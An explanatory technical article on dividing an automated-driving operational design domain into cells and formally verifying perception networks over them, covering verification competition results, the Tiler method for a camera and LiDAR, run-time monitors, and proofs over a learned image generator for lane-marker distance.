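# Operational design domain analysis of neural networks for perception in automated driving and embedded systems

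## What an operational design domain is and why it is divided into cells

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system's makers intend it to work. For example, the ODD of a lane-keeping system might be motorways in dry weather and daylight. The system might use a neural network to estimate how far the car is from the middle of the lane in each forward camera image. The estimate might be accurate to within 10 centimetres for most of the day, but off by half a metre when the sun is low ahead and glare washes out the lane markings. This failure would be within the ODD because low sun is still daylight.

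The makers can narrow the ODD or train the network further. Either way, they need to know at what sun height, in which driving directions and on which road surfaces the network starts to fail. A single accuracy figure does not show this. If 200 out of 10,000 test images have low sun, and the network fails on 150 of those and on no others, its accuracy is still 98.5%. Engineers therefore divide the ODD into small parts, called cells, and judge the network in each cell separately. The record of the results is called a reliability map.

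### How the standards define the domain

The term comes from road vehicles. SAE International's *J3016* (2018), the standard that sets out the levels of driving automation, defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". These can include limits on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. One example in the standard is a driverless vehicle that operates only on a military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. SAE revised the standard in 2021, but BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, still quotes the 2018 wording.

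When a vehicle leaves its ODD, a system at level 3 of the SAE scale prompts a human to take over. At level 4, the vehicle must be able to reach what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition without human help, for instance by stopping at the roadside.

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sorts the attributes of an ODD into three groups. Scenery elements are fixed features such as road types, lanes, junctions, signs and surfaces. Environmental conditions cover temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particulates, illumination (including low sun) and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. ISO also distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the real conditions where the vehicle is deployed, and acknowledges that no practical ODD definition will cover everything that occurs there. The standard provides terms for the attributes but no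 procedures for testing them. Engineers still have to decide how finely to divide each attribute and how to judge what they find.

An ODD describes the conditions in which a system is intended to operate, so a manufacturer can write "daylight" into it without knowing whether the camera network works in all daylight conditions. According to guidance from the University of York, developers who cannot demonstrate enough safety within the conditions they have defined may need to restrict those conditions further. The same reasoning applies to embedded networks without a camera, whose domain is a range for each sensor reading.

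### What a network computes and what a verifier does

A perception network is a fixed mathematical function. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels enters it as 3,072 numbers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple non-linear function to them, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer outputs one number for a lane position, or a score for each class if the task is to name an object. Training sets the weights from labelled examples, and they do not change afterwards. Whether any image in a given set leads to a wrong output therefore has a definite answer, even if nobody knows it.

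A verifier is a program that looks for that answer. It needs a specification, which is a precise statement of which inputs to consider and which outputs are correct for them. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the field compares verifiers on problems that each consist of a network, a specification and a time limit. A verifier earns 10 points for correctly proving that the specification holds for every input in the set, or for finding a correct counterexample, which is an input for which the network breaks the specification. It earns nothing if it stops undecided and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

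Most proofs rely on sound bounds, which are computed ranges that contain every output the network can produce for a given set of inputs but may be wider than necessary. If every value in the range satisfies the specification, so does the network on those inputs. Bound propagation computes such a range by passing the whole set of inputs through the network layer by layer.

A toy network shows how bound propagation works and how it can fail. The network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons, which compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Its output is their sum, which equals the absolute value of x and so never exceeds 1. Bound propagation looks at the neurons one at a time. Each can take any value from 0 to 1, so the computed range for the sum is 0 to 2. This range is sound but loose, because the calculation doesn't account for the fact that no input drives both neurons to 1 at once. If the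 specification requires an output of at most 1.5, the network meets it, but the bound does not prove it. Splitting the input range at zero fixes this, because one of the neurons then stays at 0 on each half. The computed range shrinks to 0 to 1 on both halves, which proves the requirement for the whole input range.

Verifiers repeat such cuts automatically, a technique called branch and bound. Kaulen and colleagues report that the best tools have converged on combining it with bound propagation on graphics processors. Dividing an ODD into cells has the same effect from outside the verifier, because a smaller set of inputs gives tighter bounds.

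### Why one proof over the whole domain fails

Ideally, a single proof would show that the position computed from any image the lane camera can deliver anywhere in the ODD is within 10 centimetres of the true position. There are three obstacles to such a proof.

The network may be wrong somewhere in the domain. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, observe that failures of machine-learning models are so easy to find that a perfect model of any real-world task seems unlikely. A single counterexample refutes the claim about the whole domain, but the developers learn about only one image from it. They also cannot repair the fault as they would in an ordinary program. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a network that mistakes a cat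 for a dog. The error cannot be traced to a particular place in the code, because the network's output depends on a multitude of parameters whose individual meanings nobody knows.

The network may also be right without the verifier being able to prove it, because time runs out or the bounds stay too loose. How soon this happens depends on the size of the network and how many of its inputs vary. Two benchmarks from the 2025 competition show the range. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions, have five inputs and 300 neurons each. Three tools settled all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. When researchers first posed these problems, some took days and some never finished.

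The CIFAR-100 benchmark consists of small photographs, 3,072 numbers each, and two networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the competition, settled 129 of 200 problems, or 64.5%, at 100 seconds each. The 95% reported for NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, is hard to credit. NNV reported 190 proofs, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the 200 problems, so at least 19 of those proofs conflict with a counterexample. The 64.5% probably understates what α,β-CROWN would manage on photographs picked at random, because the benchmark's proposers had removed those that a basic method could already prove. However, the photographs are tiny compared with the images from a driving camera, which commonly have more than a million pixels. To enter YOLOv2, a well-known object detector, in the competition, its proposers had to replace its main part with a much smaller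 network that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels.

Proofs over an entire domain exist for networks with few inputs. The cersyve benchmark in the same competition requires properties to hold throughout the bounded state space of a control task, which has two to six dimensions. α,β-CROWN settled all of the benchmark's 12 problems. The networks have between one and four thousand parameters, and none processes images.

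The remaining obstacle is the specification. An engineer can specify the relevant inputs for ACAS Xu because each is a physical quantity with a range. Nobody can write a formula that identifies which of all possible arrays of pixel values show a motorway in low sun, let alone one that gives the true lane position in each. Anyone who had the lane-position formula could use it instead of the network. Bensalem and colleagues similarly explain that engineers turn to machine learning for functions they cannot program.

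More computing power eases the shortage of time. It does nothing about a wrong network or a missing specification.

### Why a ball of pixel changes is not a road condition

The usual way round the missing specification is to start from one image whose correct output somebody knows. The property to prove is then local robustness, which means that the output stays correct, or nearly unchanged, when the image changes a little. For an image x₀ and a small number ε, the verifier considers every image x that satisfies

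|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i,

and tries to show that all of them lead to the same class, or to a lane position close to the original one. Mathematicians call this set of images a ball around x₀. It is easy to write down, and a good part of the research on verifying image networks uses it.

A ball of this kind can be far too small to cover a road condition and, at the same time, far too large because it includes unrelated images. One benchmark in the 2025 competition sets ε to 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, which no driver would notice. Glare can brighten a patch of grey road by 150 steps. A ball of 128 steps would still not cover that glare, yet every ball of that size contains the uniformly mid-grey image. If two images show the car at opposite edges of the lane, both of their balls contain this grey image. The network cannot assign it to both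 edges, so robustness must fail for at least one of the two images, however well the network performs on real roads. The ball lets each pixel vary independently, whereas the sun changes pixels together, in patterns that depend on its height, the direction of the road and the camera lens.

Robustness does not imply correctness either, because a network that is off by half a metre on x₀ and on every input near it is still perfectly robust there. A proof around one image also does not show how the network behaves ten metres further down the road.

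What the makers of the lane camera want is correctness over a domain of conditions. Let c be a short list of numbers, such as the height of the sun and the sideways position of the car. Let g(c) be the image that results, N the network, y(c) the true lane position and τ the tolerance. The requirement is

|N(g(c)) − y(c)| ≤ τ for every c in the domain.

The true position is known, since it is one of the numbers in c. The difficult part is now g, which turns conditions into images and may be a geometric model of the camera, a simulator, a learned image generator or a stock of recordings. A proof holds for the images that g produces, and for real images only to the extent that g's images resemble them.

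Kaulen and colleagues list two benchmarks that partly do this. One connects a generative model to a classifier of handwritten digits, so that the verifier checks learned distortions instead of arbitrary pixel changes. Its proposers say that such real-world shifts are studied less than hand-made perturbations. The other, MetaRoom, covers the images a camera produces as it moves inside a room. Two tools solved 99 of its 100 problems, but the set is small and the camera moves only about a hundredth of a millimetre either way. Covering one metre of camera travel would take 50,000 intervals of that size.

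### Choosing, dividing, judging and mapping

In these analyses, engineers first choose a few dimensions of the ODD that are likely to matter and that they can set or measure. For the lane camera, these might be the height of the sun, from 0 to 60 degrees, and the sideways position of the car, from one metre left of the middle to one metre right. Steps of 3 degrees and 10 centimetres divide each dimension into 20 intervals, which gives 400 cells. Some dimensions are categories rather than numbers, such as the kind of junction. For automatic trains, Wiesbrock takes such categories from an ontology, a structured list of the things in a domain with their attributes and relations.

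Next, engineers judge the cells. It makes sense to look for counterexamples first, because finding one usually takes less work than completing a proof. Bensalem and colleagues build this order into their framework, which uses formal verification only when the search for failures finds none. Engineers can divide an undecided cell again, as with the toy network. The results go into the map, which for the lane camera might show failures in nearly every cell with the sun below 9 degrees and scattered undecided cells above that angle.

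Then they retrain the network with more recorded or synthetic images from the failing cells. After that they have to evaluate every cell again, including those where the network did well, because retraining can change any weight in the network. A proof about the old weights does not carry over to the new ones, and the network may improve in low sun but get worse at noon. Where retraining does not help, the engineers can remove the failing cells from the ODD and add a run-time monitor, which checks during operation whether conditions lie where the network was shown to work. Some go further and test and approve narrow parts of the domain, called micro-ODDs, one at a time.

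The catch is the number of cells. With k steps in each of d dimensions there are k^d of them. For 20 steps, and with the competition's limit of 116 seconds as the time for each cell, the count grows like this:

| Dimensions | Cells (20 steps each) | Time on one machine at 116 seconds per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 13 hours |
| 3 | 8,000 | 11 days |
| 4 | 160,000 | 7 months |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 12 years |
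| 6 | 64 million | 235 years |

Many machines can share the work, and easy cells take far less time than the limit. But even at one second per cell, 64 million cells would take one machine two years. Six dimensions are also few for a road, since the sun's height and direction, the car's sideways position and heading, and the wetness and wear of the lane markings already make six.

Coarser steps reduce the number of cells quickly, and five steps in each of six dimensions make only 15,625. Each cell then spans 12 degrees of sun height and 40 centimetres of lane, so the bounds are looser, and one bad corner is enough to mark the whole cell as failing. Leaving out a dimension reduces the number even more but is riskier, because that dimension still has some value in every test, usually the same one. If all the images show dry asphalt, the map provides no evidence about wet asphalt, however many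 cells it has. A sensible compromise is to start with coarse cells and divide only those that stay undecided or contain failures, but this does not help if the analysis left out the dimension that mattered.

### Proved cells and tested cells

A cell can look good on a map because the network was proven correct there or because it passed tests. Shafique, Naseer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Robust Machine Learning Systems* that a proof covers every input in a bounded region, while a test covers only the inputs tested. If the network handles 100 images drawn at random from one cell, engineers can state with 95% confidence that it fails on less than about 3% of images drawn in that way, but they cannot state that it never fails. For a camera delivering ten images a second, a 3% failure rate would mean 18 wrong lane positions a minute.

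The 2025 competition illustrates the difference. One entrant, SobolBox, samples the input set, refines the most suspicious points and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes this verdict as high-confidence but unsound. Kaulen and colleagues counted 55 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for SobolBox under strict scoring, and 437 when they allowed for small rounding differences. They list none for α,β-CROWN under either scoring method.

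Proofs also have limits. Verifiers can contain bugs, which is why the competition includes problems with known answers. Because of rounding, some counterexamples the organisers found violated a specification on one machine but not on another. The most important limit is that a proof for a cell covers only the images that the specification describes. If those images come from a simulator that renders glare badly, a proof for low sun may be less useful than tests on a hundred photographs taken at sunset.

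A reliability map should distinguish at least four kinds of cell: those with a proof, those that have only passed tests, those with a known counterexample and those still undecided. The network may well be reliable in an undecided cell, even though the verifier could not finish its analysis. How much a failing cell matters depends on the operational profile, which gives the probability of each condition occurring in use.

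## A camera on a fixed road and a LiDAR sign: error bounds for every tile

The image function g is easiest to write down for a nearly empty scene. In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, Yang and Rinard (2019) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used a straight, flat road with three painted lines. They bounded a network's error on every image that a camera could take there within a stated range of positions. They believe this was the first systematic way to specify correctness for a perception network over a whole domain. Their algorithm, Tiler, divides the domain into cells called tiles and computes an error bound for each.

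### States, images and true values

A specification for Tiler has three parts. The state space S contains every state of the world in which the network should work. The observation process g maps a state s to the set of inputs the sensor could produce in that state. If the sensor is noisy, this set has more than one member. The ground truth λ(s) is the correct output for the state. For a camera above a road, s could be the camera's sideways offset from the centreline and its viewing angle, g could be the camera's geometry, and λ(s) could be the offset.

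As with the lane camera, the correct output is known from the state, so the calculation can go from the state to the image, while the network has to work back from the image. In their lecture slides *Verification of Deep Learning Models*, Yang and Rinard compare this with a square-root routine, whose input x must not be negative and whose result, when squared, must differ from x by at most a small fraction of x. For a perception network, S and g replace the condition on the input, and λ and a tolerance replace the condition on the result.

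Two states can produce the same image, for instance when they differ by less than the pixels can resolve. The image then has two true values, but the network can return only one output. Yang and Rinard define the error e(x) at an image x as the largest distance between the network's output f(x) and any true value consistent with x. Ambiguity therefore raises the error. This definition is the safe choice because the vehicle could be in either state.

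### Five steps for each tile

1. Divide the state space into tiles Sᵢ that together cover all of it.
2. For each tile, find an interval [lᵢ, uᵢ] that contains the true value of every state in the tile. If the true value is the offset, this is simply the tile's range of offsets.
3. Work out which images g can produce from the tile, and enclose them in a box Bᵢ, which consists of a lowest and a highest value for each pixel.
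4. Compute an interval [l′ᵢ, u′ᵢ] that contains the network's output for every image in the box.
5. Compute the tile's error bound:

eᵢ = max(u′ᵢ − lᵢ, uᵢ − l′ᵢ).

The first term is the error if the network returns its highest output when the true value is at its lowest, and the second is the error in the reverse case. Suppose the true offset in a tile lies in [1.0, 1.2] and the network's output lies in [0.9, 1.35]. The two terms are 1.35 − 1.0 = 0.35 and 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3, so the bound is 0.35. The actual errors may be much smaller. For example, if the network returns 1.35 only for images with a true offset of 1.2, its error on those images is 0.15.

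A perfect network would return the true offset, so its outputs on this tile would range from 1.0 to 1.2. Both terms would then equal 0.2, and Tiler would report an error bound of 0.2 even though the network makes no errors. This happens because the formula uses only the ends of the two intervals, not which output belongs to which state. A network that returned 1.1 for every image in the tile would get a bound of 0.1, although it is less accurate. The bound can't be lower than half the tile's width, and it is about the full width for a network that follows the offset closely, so a tight tolerance requires narrow tiles.

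For step 4, Yang and Rinard use a mixed-integer linear program, which is an optimisation problem with linear conditions in which some variables can only be whole numbers. The weighted sums in a network are linear already, so only the ReLUs need special treatment. Suppose that a quick calculation has shown that the number v entering a ReLU lies between a and b. If b is at most 0, the output z is always 0, and if a is at least 0, z always equals v. Otherwise the program adds a switch t, which is either 0 or 1, and four conditions:

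z ≥ 0, z ≥ v, z ≤ b·t, z ≤ v − a(1 − t).

These constraints force z to equal v when t = 1 and 0 when t = 0. The solver may have to search through many combinations of switch values, so its running time depends heavily on how many neurons need a switch. Given enough time, it finds the exact highest and lowest outputs over the box. Any slack in the final bound then comes from the box and the formula in step 5.

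### Why the bounds are sound

Let x be any image the camera could deliver within the domain, and let y be any true value that could correspond to it. Then some state s in S produces x and has the true value y. The tiles cover S, so s lies in some tile Sᵢ, and y lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. The box Bᵢ contains every image from that tile, including x, so f(x) lies between l′ᵢ and u′ᵢ. The output can therefore exceed y by at most u′ᵢ − lᵢ and fall short of it by at most uᵢ − l′ᵢ, so the error is at most eᵢ.

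The largest eᵢ among all tiles is the global bound, and it holds for every image in the domain. During operation, the vehicle can also compute a local bound for a single image. It doesn't know the true state, so it cannot look up the right tile, but it can find all the boxes that contain the image and take the largest eᵢ among their tiles. The tile of the true state must be one of these, so the local bound is also sound, and it is never larger than the global one.

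The argument requires that the tiles cover the whole state space, that each interval of true values is correct, that each box contains every image from its tile, and that each output interval contains every output on its box. An oversized box only loosens the bound, but if a box misses a possible image, the argument fails for that image. On a rectangular grid, the conditions on tiles and true values are trivial, and the solver ensures the one on outputs. The condition on boxes depends on g and is the one in doubt for a real camera.

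### The road experiment

The road scene has a lane 50 units wide on each side of the centreline. Yang and Rinard suggest reading one unit as about 5 centimetres, which makes each lane 2.5 metres wide and puts the camera 1 metre above the road. The side lines are white, the centreline is light grey, the road is dark grey and the sky is black. The camera can be up to 40 units to either side of the centreline and can point up to 60 degrees away from the direction of the road. It takes greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels.

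To find a pixel's brightness, the program follows a ray from the pixel through the camera's focal point and takes the brightness of the spot where the ray lands. In the top half of the image, every ray ends in the sky. In the bottom half, the landing spot sweeps over a patch of road as the camera moves within a tile. The road's brightness depends only on sideways position, so the program needs only the patch's leftmost and rightmost positions. These occur at the corners of the tile or at a few other points that are easy to calculate. The range of brightness between them is the pixel's range in the box.

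These ranges can be wide even for tiny tiles. Yang and Rinard's main run used tiles of 0.1 units (about 5 millimetres) by 0.1 degrees. With the camera pointing along the road, a pixel just below the horizon shows a spot about 250 units ahead. A turn of 0.1 degrees moves this spot sideways by about 0.44 units, and the camera's shift adds another 0.1. At the edge of a side line, the brightness rises from dark grey to white over 2 units. By this arithmetic, one pixel can vary by almost 50 of the 255 brightness steps within a single tile, while a pixel on plain road does not vary at all. A ball with the same ε for every pixel would have to allow that much variation at every pixel.

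The network has two convolutional layers, which apply 16 and 32 small filters, respectively, across the whole image. A layer of 100 neurons follows, then two outputs, one for the offset and one for the angle. Yang and Rinard trained it on 130,000 images from the same imaging program, with offsets up to 50 units and angles up to 70 degrees, a somewhat wider range than the proof covers.

The grid had 960,000 tiles, and each required solving four optimisation problems to find the highest and lowest values of the two outputs. The 3.84 million problems took about 15 hours on 40 processors, or just over half a second of processor time each. To see how tight the bounds were, Yang and Rinard also generated images at points 0.05 apart within each tile and recorded the largest error.

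| | Offset | Viewing angle |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the domain | 80 units (4 m) | 120° |
| Proven bound for every state | 12.66 units (63 cm) | 7.13° |
| Proven bound for 99% of the state space | 2.65 units (13 cm) | 3.69° |
| Largest error found by sampling | 9.12 units (46 cm) | 4.08° |

The true maximum error for the offset therefore lies between 46 centimetres, the largest sampled error, and 63 centimetres, the proven bound. For the angle, the proven bound is about 1.7 times the largest sampled error, so overestimation in the calculation may account for more of the bound than it does for the offset.

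The large offset bounds are confined to a small part of the grid. Yang and Rinard subtracted the sampled error from the bound in each tile and found that the network itself makes large errors in most regions with large bounds. In 99% of the state space, the difference between bound and sampled error was less than 1.41 units for the offset and 1.9 degrees for the angle. On this road, then, the large bounds mostly reflect weaknesses of the network, not of the method. Ordinary validation could easily have missed these weaknesses, because Yang and Rinard drew their 1,000 validation images evenly from the wider training range, and only about seven of them would fall in the worst 1% of the domain.

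The 99% is a share of the grid, not of driving time. A car that keeps to its lane rarely points more than 5 degrees from the road's direction, and angles within 5 degrees make up only a twelfth of the grid. If the worst 1% of the grid all lay in that strip, it would cover 12% of the strip.

### Smaller tiles and adaptive tiling

Yang and Rinard repeated the road experiment with tile sides of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Smaller tiles gave tighter bounds throughout. The running time was shortest at 0.2 and rose for larger tiles, even though a grid with sides of 0.8 has 15,000 tiles and one with sides of 0.2 has 240,000. Larger tiles have wider pixel ranges, so many more neurons need a switch, and each problem takes much longer to solve.

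To compare tile sizes, they counted a tile as verified if its bounds were at most 2.65 units and 3.69 degrees. Tiles with sides of 0.2 verified 85.2% of the state space, but tiles with sides of 0.4 verified only 13.5%. The limit from step 5 explains little of this drop, since an extra 0.2 units is small compared with the 2.65 threshold. The boxes are a more likely cause. With tiles of 0.4, the spot 250 units ahead moves sideways by more than 2 units, so a pixel at the edge of a line can take any value from dark grey to white. The box treats such pixels as varying independently, so it contains many images with ragged or broken lines that no camera in the tile could take. The network's outputs on those images widen the interval in step 4.

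Tiler can also adjust the tile size during verification. The adaptive version started with tiles of 0.2 and gave the solver 5 seconds per problem. It split a tile into four whenever the tile missed the thresholds or the solver ran out of time, and stopped splitting at 0.05. This verified 99.7% of the state space in 9.05 hours, whereas a fixed grid of 0.05 needed 45.5 hours for the same share. More than 80% of the state space needed no splitting.

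Yang and Rinard set both thresholds at the error bounds the network had met in 99% of the state space, and describe them only as examples, so the 99.7% does not show that the network is good enough for driving. The lane camera, with its tolerance of 10 centimetres, would need a threshold of 2 units, which fewer tiles would meet.

### The shape of a sign from LiDAR

A later version of the paper adds an experiment with a different sensor and a different kind of output. The sensor is a LiDAR, which measures distances by timing the reflections of laser beams. It has 32 by 32 beams and faces a sign on a pole, which the network classifies as a square, a triangle or a circle. The sensor can be 30 to 60 units from the sign and up to 45 degrees to either side. The state space consists of the distance, the angle and the shape, which is a category.

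Each tile contains only one shape, so the correct answer is the same throughout the tile, and the tile's width adds no error. In step 4, the solver minimizes the margin by which the correct shape's score exceeds each of the other two scores. If neither margin can fall below zero, Tiler verifies the tile. Otherwise, it gives no guarantee for that tile.

The distance readings contain normally distributed noise, which is unbounded, so no finite box can contain every possible reading. Yang and Rinard extend each beam's range by five standard deviations in both directions. With all 1,024 beams taken together, more than 99.9% of the measurements from any state in a tile then fall inside its box. The proof for a verified tile therefore covers at least 99.9% of measurements, though the network may also be right on the rest.

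They verified two networks. The first has real-valued weights, two convolutional layers of 16 filters each and a layer of 100 neurons. The second is binarised, meaning that every weight is −1, 0 or 1 and every neuron outputs 0 or 1. Verifying it is therefore a purely logical problem, which a specialised solver can handle much faster.

| Network | Tiles per shape | Share verified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
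| Real-valued | 5,400 | 96.9% | 4.8 hours |
| Real-valued | 21,600 | 98.6% | 9.9 hours |
| Real-valued | adaptive | 98.6% | 2.1 hours |
| Binarised | 5,400 | 96.3% | 35 seconds |
| Binarised | 21,600 | 98.3% | 3 minutes |
| Binarised | adaptive | 98.3% | 35 seconds |

The binarised network loses only 0.3 percentage points on the fine grid and is about 200 times faster to verify. The speedup could well be worth that loss for an engineer who has to map the domain again after every retraining.

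Yang and Rinard verified every triangle tile, so all the tiles without a guarantee belong to squares and circles. The reason may be that distant squares and circles produce similar LiDAR readings, although they do not say so. At a distance of 60 units, neighbouring beams are 1.5 units apart, so fewer than seven span a sign 10 units wide. At that resolution, a circle differs from a square only by a few beams at the corners. Some of those beams may hit the sign from one end of a tile and miss it from the other, so the box must allow both readings.

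A tile without a guarantee does not necessarily contain a failure. Yang and Rinard inspected several misclassified inputs from the boxes of such tiles. Some looked nothing like the true shape and were in the box only because it contains more than the sensor can produce. Others did look like the true shape, and on those the network does seem fragile. Tiles with the first kind of input should be marked as undecided on a reliability map, and smaller tiles can settle some of them, as the finer grid did. For tiles with the second kind, it would make sense to generate measurements from actual states in the tile and check whether the network also fails on those. Yang and Rinard propose such directed testing as a use of their method, but they do not retrain either network, so the experiments do not show whether more data from the weak tiles would help.

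### Flagging inputs outside the specification

A proof about a domain is of little use on the road unless the vehicle can tell when it has left that domain. Tiler keeps the boxes from step 3, so a run-time monitor can check whether a new image lies in any of them. If the image lies in none of them, g cannot have produced it from any state in S, so the monitor flags it.

A new image that lies in a box need not come from the specified scene, because the boxes are larger than the sets of images they enclose. In the 2019 version of the paper, Yang and Rinard say they know of no practical way to test exactly whether an image belongs to the domain. They can guarantee that the box also contains an image from the domain whose output is within the proven error, and that the output for the new image falls in the same proven interval. In talk slides on the same work, they also assume that images so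 close together have similar true values. This is often reasonable, but the proof was meant to replace assumptions of this kind.

Checking all the boxes took 1.04 seconds per image, too slow for a moving car. A faster search starts from the network's output. If the image belongs to the domain, the true offset lies within 12.66 units of the output and the true angle within 7.13 degrees, so the monitor can skip tiles outside those ranges. That leaves at most about 4% of the grid, and the search time fell to 0.04 seconds. The monitor must also keep the boxes in memory, and at one byte for each limit, 960,000 boxes of 1,024 pixels take up about 2 gigabytes, a lot for an embedded computer.

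Yang and Rinard tested the monitor on 500 images from the domain, 500 with random noise added to every pixel, and 500 from a road with wider lanes and a double centreline. It made no mistakes. The noisy images were an easy test because the sky in this scene is always exactly black. The boxes therefore allow no other value in the top half of the image, and a single altered sky pixel triggers the flag. The changed road is a more convincing test, although it differs from the original in two visible ways.

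### A scene known exactly

Every real photograph contains some sensor noise, even in the sky, so the monitor would reject it. That would be correct, because the proof covers only images that the imaging program can produce, and the program includes no shadows, worn paint, other cars or bends. The network was also trained only on images from this program.

Yang and Rinard expect their method to work well where the state space has few dimensions and the observation process can be modeled precisely. Others have doubted how useful this is for real perception. Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues (2021) write that the correctness of perception models is "hard if not impossible to specify". They start instead from the safety requirement of the whole system and infer from it a simpler description of the perception model that keeps the system safe. Like Yang and Rinard, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues assume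 a known scene. In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, they look for regions of a given 3D scene within which a camera captures identical images.

The objection can be partly answered, because the soundness argument holds for any method that encloses all possible images of a tile, not just ray tracing. If sensor noise has a known limit, the program can widen every pixel range by that amount, much as in the LiDAR experiment. If the brightness of the road surface varies, it can become another dimension of the state space. But wider ranges loosen the bounds, as the large tiles did. Twenty steps of road brightness would turn the 15 hours of the main run into 12.5 days if the time per tile stayed the same, and the factor of five that adaptive tiling saved on the road would not make up for that.

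A condition that nobody thought to include is a harder problem. Suppose the camera sits 1.2 metres above the road instead of 1 metre, and the lanes and lines are also 20% wider. A camera image does not reveal absolute size, so this road produces exactly the same images as the specified one, but at offsets that are 20% larger. When the car is 1.2 metres from the centreline, the camera produces the image specified for 1 metre, and an otherwise perfect network is off by 20 centimetres. The monitor accepts the image because it lies in a box, and no other check on the pixels could distinguish the two roads. Someone would have to measure the camera's height or the width of the lanes to notice that the proof no longer applies.

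Noise and road brightness have simple formulas, but nobody has an exact formula for shadows, dirt or worn asphalt. Later work replaces the hand-written geometry with an image generator trained on recordings.

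## Distance to a lane marker: proofs over a learned image generator

If a neural network can learn the image function g from examples, engineers do not have to write a formula for it. In *Generate and Verify* (2020), Serrano, Sylla and Warren of HRL Laboratories trained a network to generate the image that a forward camera would take from a given position beside a lane marker. They then connected this generator to the perception network they wanted to check, which estimates the distance to the marker.

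The image generator, called a decoder, takes two inputs and produces an image. The inputs are d, the distance in metres from the vehicle to the marker (negative when the vehicle is to its left), and θ, the yaw angle between the vehicle's heading and the marker. The perception network then estimates d from the image. Together, the two networks form a single function from (d, θ) to an estimated distance, so a verifier can search two physical variables with known ranges instead of 256 pixel values. If it finds a failure, it returns a distance and an angle, which an engineer can use without looking at the image.

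### Two small networks

Serrano and colleagues collected 10,000 training images of a single-lane road in AirSim, a driving simulator, keeping the camera's pitch and roll fixed. They converted each image to greyscale, cut out a fixed square, turned every pixel black or white and shrank the result to 16 by 16 pixels. Both networks learned from these images and their known positions.

The decoder has two layers of 64 ReLU neurons and a last layer that expands 64 numbers into 256 pixels. The perception network averages the pixels in blocks of four to produce an 8 by 8 image, which feeds one layer of 64 neurons and then a single output. Its neurons use the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), a smooth S-shaped curve, instead of ReLU. The layer sizes imply about 8,600 weights across the two networks. The smaller of the CIFAR-100 networks in the 2025 verification competition has almost 300 times as many.

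### The property for each cell and the proof map

Let G be the decoder, P the perception network and B a cell. The property to prove is

|P(G(d, θ)) − d| < ε for every (d, θ) in B.

In the first experiment, the tolerance ε is 0.25 metres. The true distance d is a variable in the formula, so the solver compares each estimate with the true distance at the same point. The solver may take longer on a wide cell, but the cell's width does not add to the error as it does in Tiler.

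Serrano and colleagues record the results in a reliability map with three values, which they call a proof map. A cell gets −1 if the solver proved the property for the whole cell, 1 if the solver found a counterexample in it, and 0 if the solver could do neither.

### How dReal reaches a verdict

The solver, dReal, decides whether a formula over real numbers can be true. For each cell, the question is whether any (d, θ) in it gives an error of at least 0.25 metres. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, describe the method, called branch and prune:

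1. Start with a list that contains one box, the whole cell.
2. Take a box from the list and prune it, which means cutting away any part where interval arithmetic shows that the formula cannot be true.
3. If nothing remains, discard the box. If the remainder is still larger than a preset size, halve it and put both halves on the list.
4. If a remainder is smaller than the preset size, stop and return it as a possible solution. If the list runs empty, report that no solution exists.

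Gao and colleagues illustrate pruning with the equation x − y² = 0, where x lies between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 4. If y is between 2 and 4, then y² is between 4 and 16, so x − y² lies between −15 and −2 and cannot be zero. The solver can therefore drop the upper half of the range for y in a single step.

An empty list proves that the cell has no failure. Gao and colleagues show that this answer, "unsat", is always correct if pruning never removes a true solution. The other answer, "δ-sat", means only that the formula becomes true if its terms may deviate by a small amount δ. With δ = 0.001, the solver may return a point where the error is only 0.249 metres. It can therefore answer δ-sat for a cell where the largest error is 0.2495 metres, even though the network meets the tolerance there.

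Running both networks at the returned point shows whether the error there exceeds the tolerance. If it does, the cell has a counterexample; otherwise the cell stays undecided, and the user can try again with a smaller δ. Serrano and colleagues warn that this may never lead to a verdict, however small δ becomes. They also ran the networks at the centre of every cell before starting dReal, since a failure there makes the search unnecessary.

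### Where the network failed

The first experiment used a grid of 20 by 20 cells. The perception network's estimate was provably within 25 centimetres of the true distance in 218 of the 400 cells (54.5%). Another 56 cells (14%) contained counterexamples, and 126 (31.5%) remained undecided.

The failures were in two opposite corners of the map, one close to the marker at negative yaw angles and the other almost 3 metres away at positive ones. The decoder may be at fault there rather than the perception network, because if it draws the marker in the wrong place, even a perfect perception network gives the wrong distance. An engineer could check which is at fault by placing the simulated car at the distance and angle of the counterexample and running the perception network on the simulator's image. Serrano and colleagues do not report such a check.

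The paper also gives two different ranges for the grid. In one place, the distance runs from −3 to −0.37 metres and the yaw angle from −0.03 to 0.17 radians (about −2 to 10 degrees). In another, the distance runs from −3 to 0 metres and the angle from −0.1 to 0.2 radians (about −6 to 11 degrees). Both ranges fit 400 cells, so the cell count cannot be used to tell which is correct, but the smaller domain has 58% of the area of the larger. The discrepancy matters most near the marker, because if the smaller range is correct, the map does not cover the last 37 centimetres, where an error in a lane-keeping system is most serious.

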